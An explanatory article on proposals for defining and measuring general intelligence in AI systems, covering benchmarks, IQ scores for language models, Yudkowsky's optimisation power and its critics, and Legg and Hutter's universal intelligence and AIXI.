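# Defining and measuring general intelligence in AI systems by inputs and outputs

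## The problem of measuring intelligence in machines

General intelligence in an artificial system is the ability to do well across many kinds of task. Researchers have not agreed on a definition or a unit for it. One family of proposals treats an AI system as an economist treats a factory, as a producer whose output on many tasks depends on inputs such as computing power, data and time. Another defines intelligence only by results, either the goals a system achieves or how rare the outcomes it achieves are among all possible outcomes.

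Psychologists have measured intelligence in people for more than a century, but machines differ from people in ways that people do not differ from each other. Memorising digits and doing sums, once considered signs of a good mind, are trivial for a computer. Legg and Hutter (2007) point out in *Universal Intelligence* that machines can also have unfamiliar bodies, senses and surroundings, and they look for a measure that would cover humans, dogs, flies, robots and chatbots.

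A measure would also help to track progress. Researchers now do this mostly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a score. For one benchmark, Humanity's Last Exam, nearly 1,000 experts wrote graduate-level questions, and the organisers threw out any that a leading AI model could already answer. In early 2025, OpenAI's o1 scored 8% on it and GPT-4o scored 2.7%, though chatbots were scoring above 90% on popular tests (University of Sydney, 2026). In November 2026 Anthropic reported, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 74.2% with tools. That is a great advance, but a point on the exam is not a fixed unit of ability. The scores started low because of how the organisers picked the questions, and nobody knows whether the last thirty points took more ability than the first thirty.

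A third reason comes from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), in which the British statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine that far surpassed humans in every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and so could design even better ones. An "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. Good's definition of such a machine sets a threshold but no scale, while the claim that intelligence would grow requires a quantity that can increase. Good also guessed that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human ability, doubling the cost would probably make it ultraintelligent. Checking that guess would require knowing how much intelligence a given amount of spending produces.

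Brock (2026) argues in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* that nobody has justified the assumption that intelligence comes in quantities, and quotes the psychologist Edwin Boring, who wrote in 1923 that "Intelligence is what the tests test." This is a strong objection to any single number offered as a machine's amount of intelligence, but a much weaker one to recording what a machine achieves under stated conditions, which an observer can do without deciding what intelligence is.

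### Basic terms

An agent is a system that receives observations and chooses actions. Its environment is whatever responds to those actions with new observations and, in some definitions, a reward, which is a number that indicates how well the agent is doing. Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a game. Before someone tosses two 50-cent coins, the player guesses how many will land heads, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. The player is the agent, the guess is the action, the way the coins land is the observation, and the reward is either a dollar or nothing. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess one head, which comes up half the time. With heavily biased coins, an agent that learns from earlier tosses will switch to a different guess. A task, here, is any job with a standard for doing it well, such as winning this game or translating a letter.

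Goals must be written down in some form, such as a preference ordering or a utility function. A preference ordering ranks outcomes from worst to best but does not show how much better one is than another. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, which shows the relative gaps between them, but its zero point and unit size are arbitrary. For example, a chess player might assign 0 to a loss, 1 to a draw and 3 to a win. Multiplying each value by 5 and adding 3 gives 3, 8 and 18. The player's preferences have not changed, but someone who draws every game now averages 8 instead of 1.

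The terms input and output come from economics. Inputs are the data, time, electricity and human help that a system uses. Output is what it produces, such as working programs, proofs or games won. The most important input for AI is compute, the amount of calculation used to train or run a system.

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, acquire their abilities in two main stages. In pretraining, the model predicts each fragment of an enormous quantity of text from the fragments before it. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the errors. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as solving mathematical problems or repairing software, a grader scores the attempts, and the procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Both stages use compute. Pretraining also requires text, and reinforcement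 learning requires tasks that can be graded. The finished model also uses compute each time it answers a question.

### The exchange of October 2008

The dispute between the two approaches goes back to a few days of posts on a blog. On 28 October 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, proposed that intelligence is "efficient cross-domain optimization", meaning the power to steer events towards preferred outcomes in many fields while using few resources. *Seq Rerun Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization* later summarised this as optimisation power divided by either the resources needed or the amount of earlier optimisation that went into building the system. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, objected to the division and said Yudkowsky needed a production function, which gives the output obtainable from each combination of inputs.

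Yudkowsky replied on 29 October with *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), which lists what he expected of a good definition and invites economists to show how production theory could meet those expectations. On 12 November, he and Hanson began a larger debate about whether AI systems could improve themselves very quickly. Their posts from that debate fill most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

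### What a definition should do

Yudkowsky's list has eight criteria, several of which he explains by analogy with flight.

- A definition should separate form from function. The Turing test, which a machine passes if judges cannot tell its typed conversation from a person's, does not. Anything indistinguishable from a bird can certainly fly, but knowing this is no help in building an aeroplane. (Legg and Hutter mention a person who failed such a test because, a judge explained, no human could know so much about Shakespeare.)
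- It should be quantitative. An engineer needs to calculate how much lift will get the machine off the ground, and how close the present design comes.
- It should apply beyond humans. Yudkowsky imagines the Wright brothers working to a "Fly-Q" test standardised on the average pigeon.
- It should allow comparison between systems with different goals. Average utility fails here, because anyone can raise it by rescaling the numbers.
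- It should let an observer infer a system's goals from its behaviour, instead of assuming them at the start.
- It should give credit for creative shortcuts. Chess forbids a player to pluck the opponent's queen off the board, but real life mostly has no such rule.
- It should be testable.
- It should agree with clear cases. A system that can build a Dyson sphere, a structure around a star that captures its energy, must score very high. A system that could not build a wooden wagon, even if it had hands and wanted to, must not.

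No definition meets all eight in full, because some of them conflict. Testability, for example, conflicts with allowing creative shortcuts. To get a repeatable score, a tester sets a task, fixes the permitted moves and counts the successes. A chess rating is meaningful only because all players follow the same rules, and under those rules the agent that removes the queen has cheated and scores nothing. If the tester drops the rules to reward ingenuity, the agent could do any number of things, and nobody can decide beforehand how to score each result. Yudkowsky gives up testability, conceding that nobody can compute his measure exactly for a real-world problem, though various methods might estimate it.

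Legg and Hutter also define intelligence separately from any test for it, and they defend this choice by comparing it to the definition of randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity, even though no finite set of checks can establish that a sequence meets this definition. If they had defined it as a sequence that passes certain checks, someone could build a perfectly regular sequence that passes them all. This is a good argument against defining intelligence by any list of questions. It leaves open how close a practical test comes to the ideal, which is most of the problem for anyone comparing two actual systems.

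Making intelligence testable also conflicts with comparing systems that have different goals, because a tester has to pick some goal to score. Experimenters who work with animals face this problem because they cannot tell a rat what they want it to do. They reward it with food instead, and when it fails, they may not know whether the task was too hard or the rat never found out what the task was.

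Inferring goals from behaviour can make chance outcomes look like successes. The lottery numbers on 28 October 2008 were 6-39-45-46-48-36. An observer free to suppose any goal could suppose that the lottery's goal was to produce exactly those numbers, and would then have to credit it with an astonishing success. Yudkowsky proposes treating complicated goals as improbable from the outset and simple ones as more likely. This avoids the problem in the lottery example but requires a judgement about which goals count as simple.

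Given trade-offs like these, it makes little sense to look for one correct definition. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026) takes this view from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, who held that a proposal to sharpen a vague concept can be more or less satisfactory, but not right or wrong. Carnap judged such proposals by their similarity to the everyday concept, their exactness, their fruitfulness for science and their simplicity. Defining intelligence as the time someone takes to run 100 metres would be exact and simple, but nothing like the everyday concept. Some loss of similarity is acceptable if science gains by it, as when zoologists stopped counting whales as fish. Yudkowsky's clear cases serve the same purpose as Carnap's similarity criterion. Chen, however, treats testability as a sign of fruitfulness and complains that most existing definitions are impractical to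 test, so everyone resorts to their own method of measurement.

### Why IQ tests do not carry over

One way to measure a machine's intelligence is to give it an IQ test. VentureBeat's *AI IQ is here* described a site that put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at about 136 on the human IQ scale in May 2026. ETtoday's *AI智商天花板再刷新！GPT-5.6離線測試IQ達136 比99%人類還高* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 scored 136 in July on unpublished questions from the evaluation platform Tracking AI, higher than 99% of people.

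An IQ score gives a person's position within a group. Test-makers scale the results so that the average is 100 and about two-thirds of people fall between 85 and 115, as Asher (2026) explains in *'It's rigged'*. A score of 130 means only that fewer people do better than at 100, not that the person has 30% more of anything. Legg and Hutter see two difficulties in scoring machines this way. Some machines may outperform others by many orders of magnitude, and the comparison group changes whenever the technology does. Comparing machines with humans instead would work only for a while. On a bell curve with the usual spread, the best of eight billion people would score about 195. Higher scores would correspond to no human performance, and almost all of an intelligence explosion would fall in that range.

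A second problem is whether the test still measures the same thing. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, compare the practice to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may well display a number, but if it displayed zero nobody would conclude that the robot was dead. They put the point formally with a standard model from psychology:

Xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ

Here Xᵢ is the score on question i, ξ is the hidden trait the test is meant to measure, αᵢ is a baseline for the question, λᵢ is how strongly the question reflects the trait, and εᵢ is noise. Test-makers estimate these values from a sample of people. To use the test on another group, they need measurement invariance, which means that test-takers with the same ξ have the same distribution of scores, whichever group they belong to. If λᵢ differs between people and language models, equal scores do not indicate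 equal amounts of the trait. Researchers can check for such differences by estimating the values separately for each group, and Sühr and colleagues want that done before anyone interprets a model's score as a measure of a human trait.

IQ tests may not work for machines as they do for people. In people, skill at one kind of mental task tends to go with skill at others, a pattern psychologists call the g-factor, so an hour of puzzles can help predict how someone will do at school. Legg and Hutter note that a computer with only specialized programs for shape patterns, number series and verbal analogies could earn a respectable IQ and be next to useless at anything else. Yudkowsky asks how much anyone would pay a chimpanzee to run a hedge fund, to illustrate that findings about the value of IQ in the labour market cover only the narrow range within one species.

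Machines may also have seen the questions before. VentureBeat reported that two models had tied at 145 on a Tracking AI ranking based on Mensa puzzles. On the platform's unpublished set, however, no model passed 130 until GPT-5.6, according to ETtoday. Familiarity with published puzzles probably explains part of the gap, although the two sets may also differ in difficulty. Good foresaw a similar problem in chess, where a program could beat a grandmaster with a stored opening trap. He called this "a hollow victory" and suggested shuffling the pieces on the back rank to produce 1,440 different starting positions.

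### Capability and efficiency

Researchers also disagree about whether a definition of intelligence should include resources. Yudkowsky includes them because he does not want natural selection to look as intelligent as human engineers. Evolution has had 3.85 billion years and, by his figure, about 10⁴⁴ experiments. He argues that engineers with the same time and number of experiments would produce something far better than biology. Legg and Hutter leave resources out. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would rate it above the human just because its brain was smaller.

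Both examples are convincing, which suggests that the word "intelligence" has two meanings. Chen recounts how Carnap found the same with "probability". Some people meant the degree to which evidence confirms a statement, others meant the long-run frequency of an event, and they misunderstood each other until they said which they meant. For intelligence, the two meanings are capability, which is what a system achieves, and efficiency, which is what it achieves for the resources it uses.

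Suppose a large computer thinks at a third-grade level, like a child of eight or nine, while a phone thinks at a second-grade level with a thousandth of the resources. The large computer is more capable and, in ordinary English, more intelligent, but the phone is far more efficient. Dividing grade by resources puts the phone ahead by a factor of about 670, but that figure is nearly meaningless because school grades are ranks, which can't be meaningfully divided or added across machines. An engineer would rather know how well the phone's program would perform on the large computer. It might reason like a university student or gain nothing from the extra hardware, and the ratio would be the same in either case. Hanson's production function would distinguish these cases because it covers the whole range of inputs.

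## Optimisation power as the rarity of the outcomes achieved

Yudkowsky measures what a system has achieved by its optimisation power, the rarity of outcomes at least as good as the one that occurred, and then divides by resources. He sketched optimisation power in *Optimization* and developed it in *Measuring Optimization Power*, which he posted the day before his definition of intelligence.

His example is a Toyota Corolla, which contains roughly 10²⁹ atoms. Only a tiny fraction of the ways to arrange those atoms would make a vehicle of any kind, and nearly every way of shuffling the parts of the air conditioner would make the car worse. Better cars are possible, but the Corolla's designers still had to find one of the rare arrangements that make a car this good.

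### Counting outcomes

The calculation has three steps:

1. Rank all the possible outcomes by the system's preference ordering.
2. Find the share of outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved, including ties.
3. Take the base-two logarithm of the reciprocal of that share.

If there are N equally weighted outcomes and n of them are at least as good as the one achieved, then:

optimisation power = log₂(N / n)

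Suppose an agent achieves the third-best of 1,024 outcomes. The share of outcomes at least as good is 3/1,024, or about one in 341, so the agent's optimisation power is log₂(1,024/3), or about 8.4 bits. The best outcome would be worth 10 bits, the 512th-best 1 bit and the worst 0. Each extra bit means that half as many outcomes are at least as good as the one achieved.

Yudkowsky compares optimisation with random selection. Someone picking outcomes at random needs, on average, about a million tries to do as well as a 20-bit outcome, about 1.1 trillion for a 40-bit outcome, and about 1.2 × 10²⁴ for an 80-bit outcome. At a billion tries per second, 40 bits would take 18 minutes and 80 bits would take 38 million years. This comparison has an advantage over an ordinary score because it doesn't require assuming that 80 points are twice as good as 40.

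A system that beats random search must have some information about where the good outcomes are. *Optimization-like Reasoning in LLMs over Expanding Search Spaces* (2026) gives an upper limit on the chance of naming the best outcome when it is equally likely to be any of N. The limit is (I + 1)/log₂N, where I is the information, in bits, that the system has gathered about the best outcome. A system therefore needs at least 19 bits to name the best of 2⁴⁰ outcomes half the time, and at least 39 bits to do the same for 2⁸⁰ outcomes.

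Bits from independent problems add up, which is convenient, but it means a system's total can grow even if the system becomes no more powerful. One commenter imagined a robot that always solves a puzzle with eight possible states, one of them best. Its total is 3 bits after the first solution and 6 after the second. The commenter suggested separating the optimisation a system exerts on one occasion from the amount it would exert on average. Averaging also keeps one lucky result from counting as ability.

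### Inferring goals from behaviour

Most systems have no written preference ordering, so an observer has to infer one. Under Yudkowsky's test, the observer can infer a goal if assuming it shortens the description of what they see by more than the length needed to state the goal. This is a version of Occam's razor known as minimum message length.

Suppose someone tosses a coin 30 times and gets a random-looking string. Describing the string takes 30 bits. Saying that a mind wanted exactly that string takes the same 30 bits, plus the bits needed to posit the mind, so the goal explains nothing. Now suppose an unknown chess program wins 100 games in a row against opponents who seemed evenly matched with it. Recording the results takes 100 bits. If the hypothesis that the program is strong and aims to win takes 40 bits to state and makes each win nearly certain, the observer saves almost 60 bits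 and can predict the next game.

The goal must also explain the system's behaviour better than any explanation without goals. If a coin always lands heads, adding that it wants to land heads explains nothing more. Goals become useful when an observer cannot predict a system's steps but can predict where it will end up, even after interfering with it. For example, an opponent of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, could not foresee its moves but could expect it to win. The test therefore depends on the observer, since a mind that could calculate the workings of a human brain in detail might not need goals to predict human behaviour.

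Hanson objected that any behaviour optimises something unless the observer starts with a narrow idea of which preferences are possible, though he added that this seemed to cause little trouble in practice. Yudkowsky replied that most things worth describing as optimisers keep the same preferences over many observations, so an observer can use early observations to predict later ones. Some behaviour fits no preference ranking. In evolution, for example, gene variant A can displace B, B can displace C, and C can displace A, and this cycle is not optimisation.

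A subtler objection challenges Yudkowsky's claim that a rare outcome is strong evidence of an optimiser. Suppose any optimiser that might be present would achieve at least 100 bits. A 10-bit outcome has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of arising without an optimiser, yet it is evidence that none was present, because an optimiser would have done far better. The objection is correct that the bit count alone is not enough. An observer has to compare how probable the result is with and without an optimiser, as the message-length test does.

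Researchers have since tried to infer systems' goals in practice. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) scores how well a utility function predicts a system's choices, and warns that any such method must exclude functions tailored to fit whatever the system did. Its experiments used small simulated decision problems. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) describes an earlier method, by Orseau and colleagues, that calculates the probability that a system is better described as an "agent" than as a "device". *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Yudkowsky had accepted part of this by tying his test to what an observer can predict. It is still a serious problem for his measure, because two observers who infer different goals will assign the same system different numbers of bits.

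### The bit string and the song

A reader named Toby challenged the measure with two tasks. In one, an agent must output ten million bits in which every two neighbouring bits match. Only two of the 2^10,000,000 possible strings qualify, all zeros and all ones. Producing either one is worth 9,999,999 bits of optimisation power, yet takes only a few lines of code. In the other, the ten million bits must make a nice song when played as an MP3 file. Many more strings qualify, so success is worth fewer bits, but the task is much harder.

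Toby guessed that the songs would outnumber the uniform strings by a factor of millions. A factor of one million would lower the score by only 20 bits. The true factor is probably far greater, since tiny changes to a recording leave it just as pleasant, but a larger factor makes the mismatch worse.

Yudkowsky replied that the uniform string looks easy because people see the short program at once and do not notice the work of inventing it. An agent that could only submit random strings to a tester, and learn whether each passed, would find the uniform string harder. Another commenter answered that if the tester gave partial credit, the uniform string would again be much easier.

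Yudkowsky considers impressiveness a more complicated notion than optimisation power, and one that has to be built out of it. Impressiveness depends on how humans simplify a search and on the level at which they approach it. Deep Blue's programmers did their work once and get credit for it once, but the program has to find good moves afresh in every game. People also ignore solutions that are obvious to them, even ones that a chimpanzee would never find. Yudkowsky thought this was one reason why so many people in 2008 said that AI had made no progress, since machines had not yet reached the level at which humans begin to count.

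The reply is a sound defence of a measure of rarity, but accepting it means accepting that the measure does not capture difficulty. Another reader compared climbing a single hill with finding the highest peak in a range. If the two landscapes are the same size, the two summits are equally rare, but a climber who always walks uphill will reach the top of the hill and probably get stuck on a lower peak in the range. Yudkowsky answered that a search is easy or hard only for a particular way of searching, and that random selection is the one neutral case.

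His definition of intelligence also requires success in many domains, which excludes a program that can only print zeros. Toby asked which domains counted. They could not be all possible ones, because the "no free lunch" theorems show that no search method beats any other when averaged over every possible problem.

### Easy goals, wealth and power

A system's goal limits how many bits it can score. One commenter described an AI that wants only to stop a certain coin from landing heads on its next toss. About half of all outcomes satisfy that goal, so the AI can score roughly one bit, even if it vaporises the coin and builds a Dyson sphere to power a search for any sign of a trick. This conflicts with Yudkowsky's own requirement that a builder of Dyson spheres score very high. He also allows an observer to rate an object by its usefulness, as with the Corolla. The sphere would score very high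 as a collector of energy, but the observer would have chosen that goal.

*Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* uses the mutual information between an agent's possible actions and the future states of the world, a measure that doesn't depend on goals. It is how much knowing the agent's action helps to predict what will happen. If an agent has 1,024 equally likely actions and each leads to a recognisably different future, the score is 10 bits. The AI with the coin would score well, but so would a vandal with as many options as an engineer, because the measure doesn't depend on which outcomes are desirable.

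Hanson commented that it was not yet clear what distinguished intelligence in this sense from wealth and power, which also allow people to achieve unlikely goals. Yudkowsky agreed that bits in a single domain were not intelligence, and the next day he added the division by resources. Other readers gave examples of the difference between intelligence and power. A village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account can bring about more than Einstein could, while a brilliant AI can bring about nothing if its computer has no network, no robot arm and nobody to talk to. *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* argues that Donald Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people accept the authority of the government he leads, not because his brain is the best optimiser on Earth.

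These cases show that optimisation power is different from intelligence, but a measure of effects on the world should still count the idiot's money. Yudkowsky argues in *Optimization* that effects are what matter in deciding whether an AI could harm or benefit humanity on a global scale, because a machine that killed everyone would be just as harmful whether or not it was "really intelligent".

### Choosing the baseline

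The score also depends on how much weight each outcome receives. If all possibilities count equally, irrelevant ones can change the score. Suppose someone is looking for the shortest program that prints the human genome. Expanding the search from programs under one gigabyte to programs under ten gigabytes makes the task no harder, since a sensible searcher starts with the short ones, but it adds 72 billion bits to the score.

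*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) therefore replaces counting with a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if the agent does nothing. Optimisation power becomes:

−log₂ P(an outcome at least as good, by default)

If the top three of the 1,024 outcomes have a combined default probability of one quarter, the third-best scores 2 bits instead of 8.4. Weighting outcomes by probability removes the absurdity in the genome example, because the long programs can have negligible probability, but someone still has to supply the probabilities. A commenter noted that a taco is easier to get in Berkeley than in a desert, and that working out how likely it is in each place is most of the problem.

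In *Algorithmic thermodynamics and three types of optimization*, Daniel C looks for a quantity that does not depend on anyone's beliefs. He uses algorithmic entropy, the length of the shortest program that can produce a description of a physical state. The choice of programming language affects this length, though arguably only slightly. A gas with all its particles in one place has low entropy because a short program can describe it. Because the laws of physics do not allow total entropy to fall, an agent that puts one part of the world in order must give off waste heat, fill its own memory with records, or use information it already shares with that part. This places a physical constraint on optimisation, but it does not determine which orderly states an agent wants.

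*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines optimisation by robustness instead of improbability. An optimising system tends to move from a wide range of starting states, called the basin of attraction, to a smaller set of target states, and continues to do so despite disturbances. For example, a program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly correcting a guess still arrives at 1.41421 if someone overwrites the guess while it is running. A billiard table with many balls in motion is not an optimising system, because moving one ball changes where all the balls come to rest.

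Flint's definition handles well a counterexample from Daniel Filan, a bottle cap that keeps water in a bottle. If each molecule would otherwise be equally likely to be inside or outside, the cap scores one bit of optimisation power per molecule, or more than 10²⁵ bits for half a litre. Flint does not count the capped bottle as an optimising system, because a molecule placed outside would not tend to return. Filan also asked whether a person's liver is an optimiser for making money, since nobody can earn a living without one. Flint replies that the person and the economy together form an optimising system, which need not contain one part that does the optimising.

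Robustness also has drawbacks as a criterion. A ball that rolls to the bottom of a valley qualifies as a weak optimising system. *Defining optimization* calls such cases "boring", since most people care about optimisation that is surprising or impressive. Flint also offers several dimensions of robustness instead of a single number, so his account is more useful for recognising optimisation than for comparing amounts of it.

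### How much better an outcome is

A ranking doesn't record how much better one outcome is than another. The second-best of three equally likely outcomes scores log₂(3/2), or about 0.58 bits, whether it is nearly as good as the best or barely better than the worst. Yudkowsky accepts that an observer needs a utility function when actions have uncertain results, and proposes counting the possible plans with at least as much expected utility as the one the agent chose. For a known outcome he uses only the ranking, which is reasonable if optimisation power should describe how hard an outcome is to reach rather than how desirable it is.

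John Wentworth brought in utilities by way of coding theory in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* (2021). An efficient code gives short descriptions to outcomes that a model considers likely. Wentworth showed that for any utility function u on a finite set of outcomes there is a model that turns high utility into short descriptions. In its simplest form:

P(x) = 2^u(x) / Z

Here Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Describing outcome x takes log₂Z − u(x) bits, so an agent that maximises expected utility also minimises the expected length of the description. Someone who wants a house is, in effect, trying to make the world match a model in which a house probably exists.

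The equivalence is exact, but it does not give a useful unit because, as *Towards Measures of Optimisation* points out, the number of bits depends on the scale chosen for utility. With utilities of 0 for a loss at chess, 1 for a draw and 3 for a win, turning a draw into a win saves 2 bits. With the equivalent utilities 3, 8 and 18, it saves 10. The paper also considers measuring utility from the worst possible outcome, but then a disaster with no chance of happening can change the scores of real outcomes.

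*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) calls a setting that shifts probability towards outcomes with high utility "optimizing power". A setting of zero leaves the starting probabilities unchanged. In the paper's example with four outcomes, a setting of 10 makes the best outcome much more likely than the others. In the Boltzmann version, multiplying all the utilities by five has the same effect as multiplying the power by five, so the effect of a given power depends on the scale of the utilities.

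*Optimisation Measures* (2023) showed that the difficulty goes deeper. It lists six requirements for a measure based on utilities:

- It should change continuously, without sudden jumps.
- Multiplying all utilities by a positive number should not affect it.
- Adding a constant to all utilities should not affect it.
- It should be zero when expected utility does not change.
- It should be greater when expected utility is greater.
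- The score of a gamble should be the average of the scores of its possible outcomes.

The post proves that any measure that meets all six requirements is expected utility on some fixed scale. One could set the zero point at the default expected utility and use the utility gap between two chosen outcomes as the unit. Such a measure is legitimate but adds no information to the utility function. Yudkowsky's measure fails three of the requirements: continuity, zero for no change, and a higher score for greater expected utility. An agent that picks blindly among 1,024 equally likely outcomes has improved nothing, yet it scores about 1.4 bits on average.

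The mathematician Scott Garrabrant proposed dropping the rule about gambles. He measures optimisation power as the smallest change to the default probabilities that would produce at least as much expected utility as the agent achieved. The size of the change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. An agent therefore gets no credit for changes that do not increase expected utility.

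Unlike a ranking, this measure accounts for how much better one outcome is than another. Take three equally likely outcomes with utilities 0, 9 and 10. Securing the middle one raises expected utility from 6.3 to 9 and scores about a third of a bit. If the utilities are 0, 1 and 10, securing the middle one lowers expected utility from 3.7 to 1, and an extended version of the measure gives it a negative score. Yudkowsky's measure, which uses only the ranking, gives 0.58 bits in both cases.

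### Rarity as a test of AI systems

*Thermodynamic Measure of Intelligence* (Chattopadhyay, 2026) replaces the ranking with a set of outcomes that are rare and valid. For a computer program, valid might mean that it runs correctly. If such outcomes have probability δ by default and P when the system acts, the score is (P − δ)/δ, which Chattopadhyay calls "lift". The score is zero if the system leaves the probability unchanged and negative if the system lowers it.

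The table compares three measures for a task with only two outcomes, success and failure, and a default chance of success of 1 in 1,024.

| Chance of success with the system | Yudkowsky's measure, on average | Garrabrant's measure | Chattopadhyay's lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,024 | 0.01 bits | 0 bits | 0 |
| 1 in 2 | 5 bits | 4 bits | 511 |
| Certain | 10 bits | 10 bits | 1,023 |

Yudkowsky's and Garrabrant's measures agree when a system is certain to succeed but differ when it succeeds half the time. Lift is not measured in bits, and it roughly halves when the chance of success halves.

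Chattopadhyay proves that, if there is a limit to how much a system can multiply the probability of any outcome, it can achieve high lift only if its internal model accurately identifies the rare, valid outcomes. He applies the measure to text by humans and GPT-5. The score depends on the choice of baseline, which could be a simple statistical model of letters or a weaker language model, so the old problem of choosing a measure over outcomes remains.

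Qin and Zhang (2026) offer something closer to a practical test in *Agentic System as Compressor*. They measure how many bits of help a system needs to reproduce a target, or anything that a checker accepts as equivalent. One method is to run the system with up to 1,024 numbered random seeds and record the number of a seed that works, which takes 10 bits. If none works, they encode the target exactly, using the model's own predictions. An extra bit shows which method they used.

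Measuring in bits can show progress that success rates miss. If a system's chance of producing the right answer rises from 2⁻¹⁰⁰ to 2⁻¹⁰, it still fails 99.9% of the time, but it needs 90 fewer bits of help. Qin and Zhang tested reversed text, chess moves, protein sequences, question answering with retrieved documents, and story compression. In all five, adding components such as tools, rules or retrieved evidence reduced the number of bits needed. The experiments were small, and a component's contribution can depend on what the system already contains. The measure covers both the model and its harness (the software that manages its memory, tools and prompts), so a low number of bits may be due to a good chess rulebook as much as to a good model.

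## Achieving goals across many environments

Optimisation power can describe a single outcome in a single setting, whereas Legg and Hutter's measure, universal intelligence, covers many settings. They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, taking "wide" to mean every environment a computer could simulate.

### The formula

An agent's universal intelligence is a weighted sum of its rewards:

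Υ(π) = Σ 2^−K(μ) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- π is the agent. For any history of observations, rewards and actions, it gives the probability of each possible next action.
- μ is an environment. For any history, it gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward.
- E is the set of all computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
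- K(μ) is the environment's complexity in bits, which makes 2^−K(μ) its weight.
- Υ, the Greek capital upsilon, is the agent's score.

The cap on total reward avoids a choice between quick and slow learners. Suppose one agent earns 0.9 per step from the start, while another earns 0.2 per step for 80 steps as it explores, then 1.0 per step. After 100 steps the totals are 90 and 36, but after 1,000 steps they are 900 and 936. A fixed discount on later rewards would build in a preference for one of these agents. With the cap, each environment has its own schedule of rewards, so quick learners do better in some environments and slower learners do better in others.

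K is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something on a chosen computer, called the reference machine. A short loop can print a trillion zeros, but printing the results of a trillion coin tosses almost certainly takes a program of about a trillion bits. An environment's complexity is the length of the shortest program that computes its probabilities, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight.

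Legg and Hutter justify these weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, most people answer 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the first four numbers, but it gives 58 next. 10 is the correct answer on an intelligence test, and the weights are meant to favour agents that reason in the same way. Such agents can still do badly through bad luck. In one of the paper's examples, a man hands over a $10 note each time a player says "yes", and plans to shoot anyone who says it in the thirteenth round. A less intelligent player who didn't notice the pattern might survive, but would do badly in most other games.

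Nobody can calculate the sum exactly, because no program can compute K in general. Finding the shortest program for something would mean running all the shorter ones, some of which never stop, and no general method can tell which. A researcher may find shorter programs but can't generally be sure that one is the shortest. The infinite number of environments is a smaller problem. *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2008) points out that a finite number of them determine all but a tiny part of any score.

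### A specialist and a generalist

Suppose there are only three environments. In the first, the same one of ten buttons always gives a reward. In the second, the rewarded button moves one place along after each press. The third is chess. A specialist plays perfect chess but presses buttons at random. A generalist learns which buttons give rewards but loses every game of chess. The complexities used here are much lower than those of real programs, to keep the arithmetic simple.

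| Environment | Complexity | Weight | Specialist's reward | Generalist's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed button | 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Moving button | 4 bits | 1/16 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Chess | 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 1 | 0 |
| Weighted total | | | 0.020 | 0.106 |

The generalist scores five times as much as the specialist. If all three environments had equal weight, the specialist would score higher, by 0.40 to 0.37. Legg and Hutter similarly rank Deep Blue below a very simple learner that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards, usually repeats the best one and occasionally tries another at random. They are less sure about people, whose brains are quite specialised for human senses, and wonder whether some learning algorithms might score higher.

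That ranking suits a measure of generality, but the weights fall so steeply that hard tasks barely count. If chess took 1,000 bits to describe, perfect play would add at most about 10⁻³⁰¹ to an agent's score. Hibbard argues that Occam's razor suits programs used as answers, since a short explanation is better than a long one. In this measure the programs are questions, and longer ones tend to be harder, so arguably they should count for more. But longer programs cannot always count for more, because infinitely many weights can have a finite total only if they shrink towards zero.

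### AIXI and the cost of computation

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000. Before each action, AIXI considers every computable environment, weighting each by its simplicity and by how well it fits the history so far. It then works through all possible futures and picks the action with the greatest expected reward.

No computer can run AIXI, since it needs the same incomputable weights as the measure. Even with the weights supplied, ten possible actions and ten possible responses per step would give 10⁴⁰ futures to examine just 20 steps ahead. A computable version, AIXItl, considers only programs with length up to l and running time up to t. Goertzel (2021), in *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, calls this version completely infeasible too, because it searches all those programs by brute force at every step, and there are more than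 10⁶⁰ of them when l is 200 bits.

Legg and Hutter defend leaving limits on computation out of their definition. They argue that a definition need not mention these limits if they are an unavoidable part of reality, and that if a new kind of computer removed them, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent. The second point is sound, but the first overlooks that agent and environment take turns in their framework, so an agent that needs a century for each move scores the same as one that makes identical moves in a second. Agents that learn from fewer observations do score higher, because they start collecting rewards sooner.

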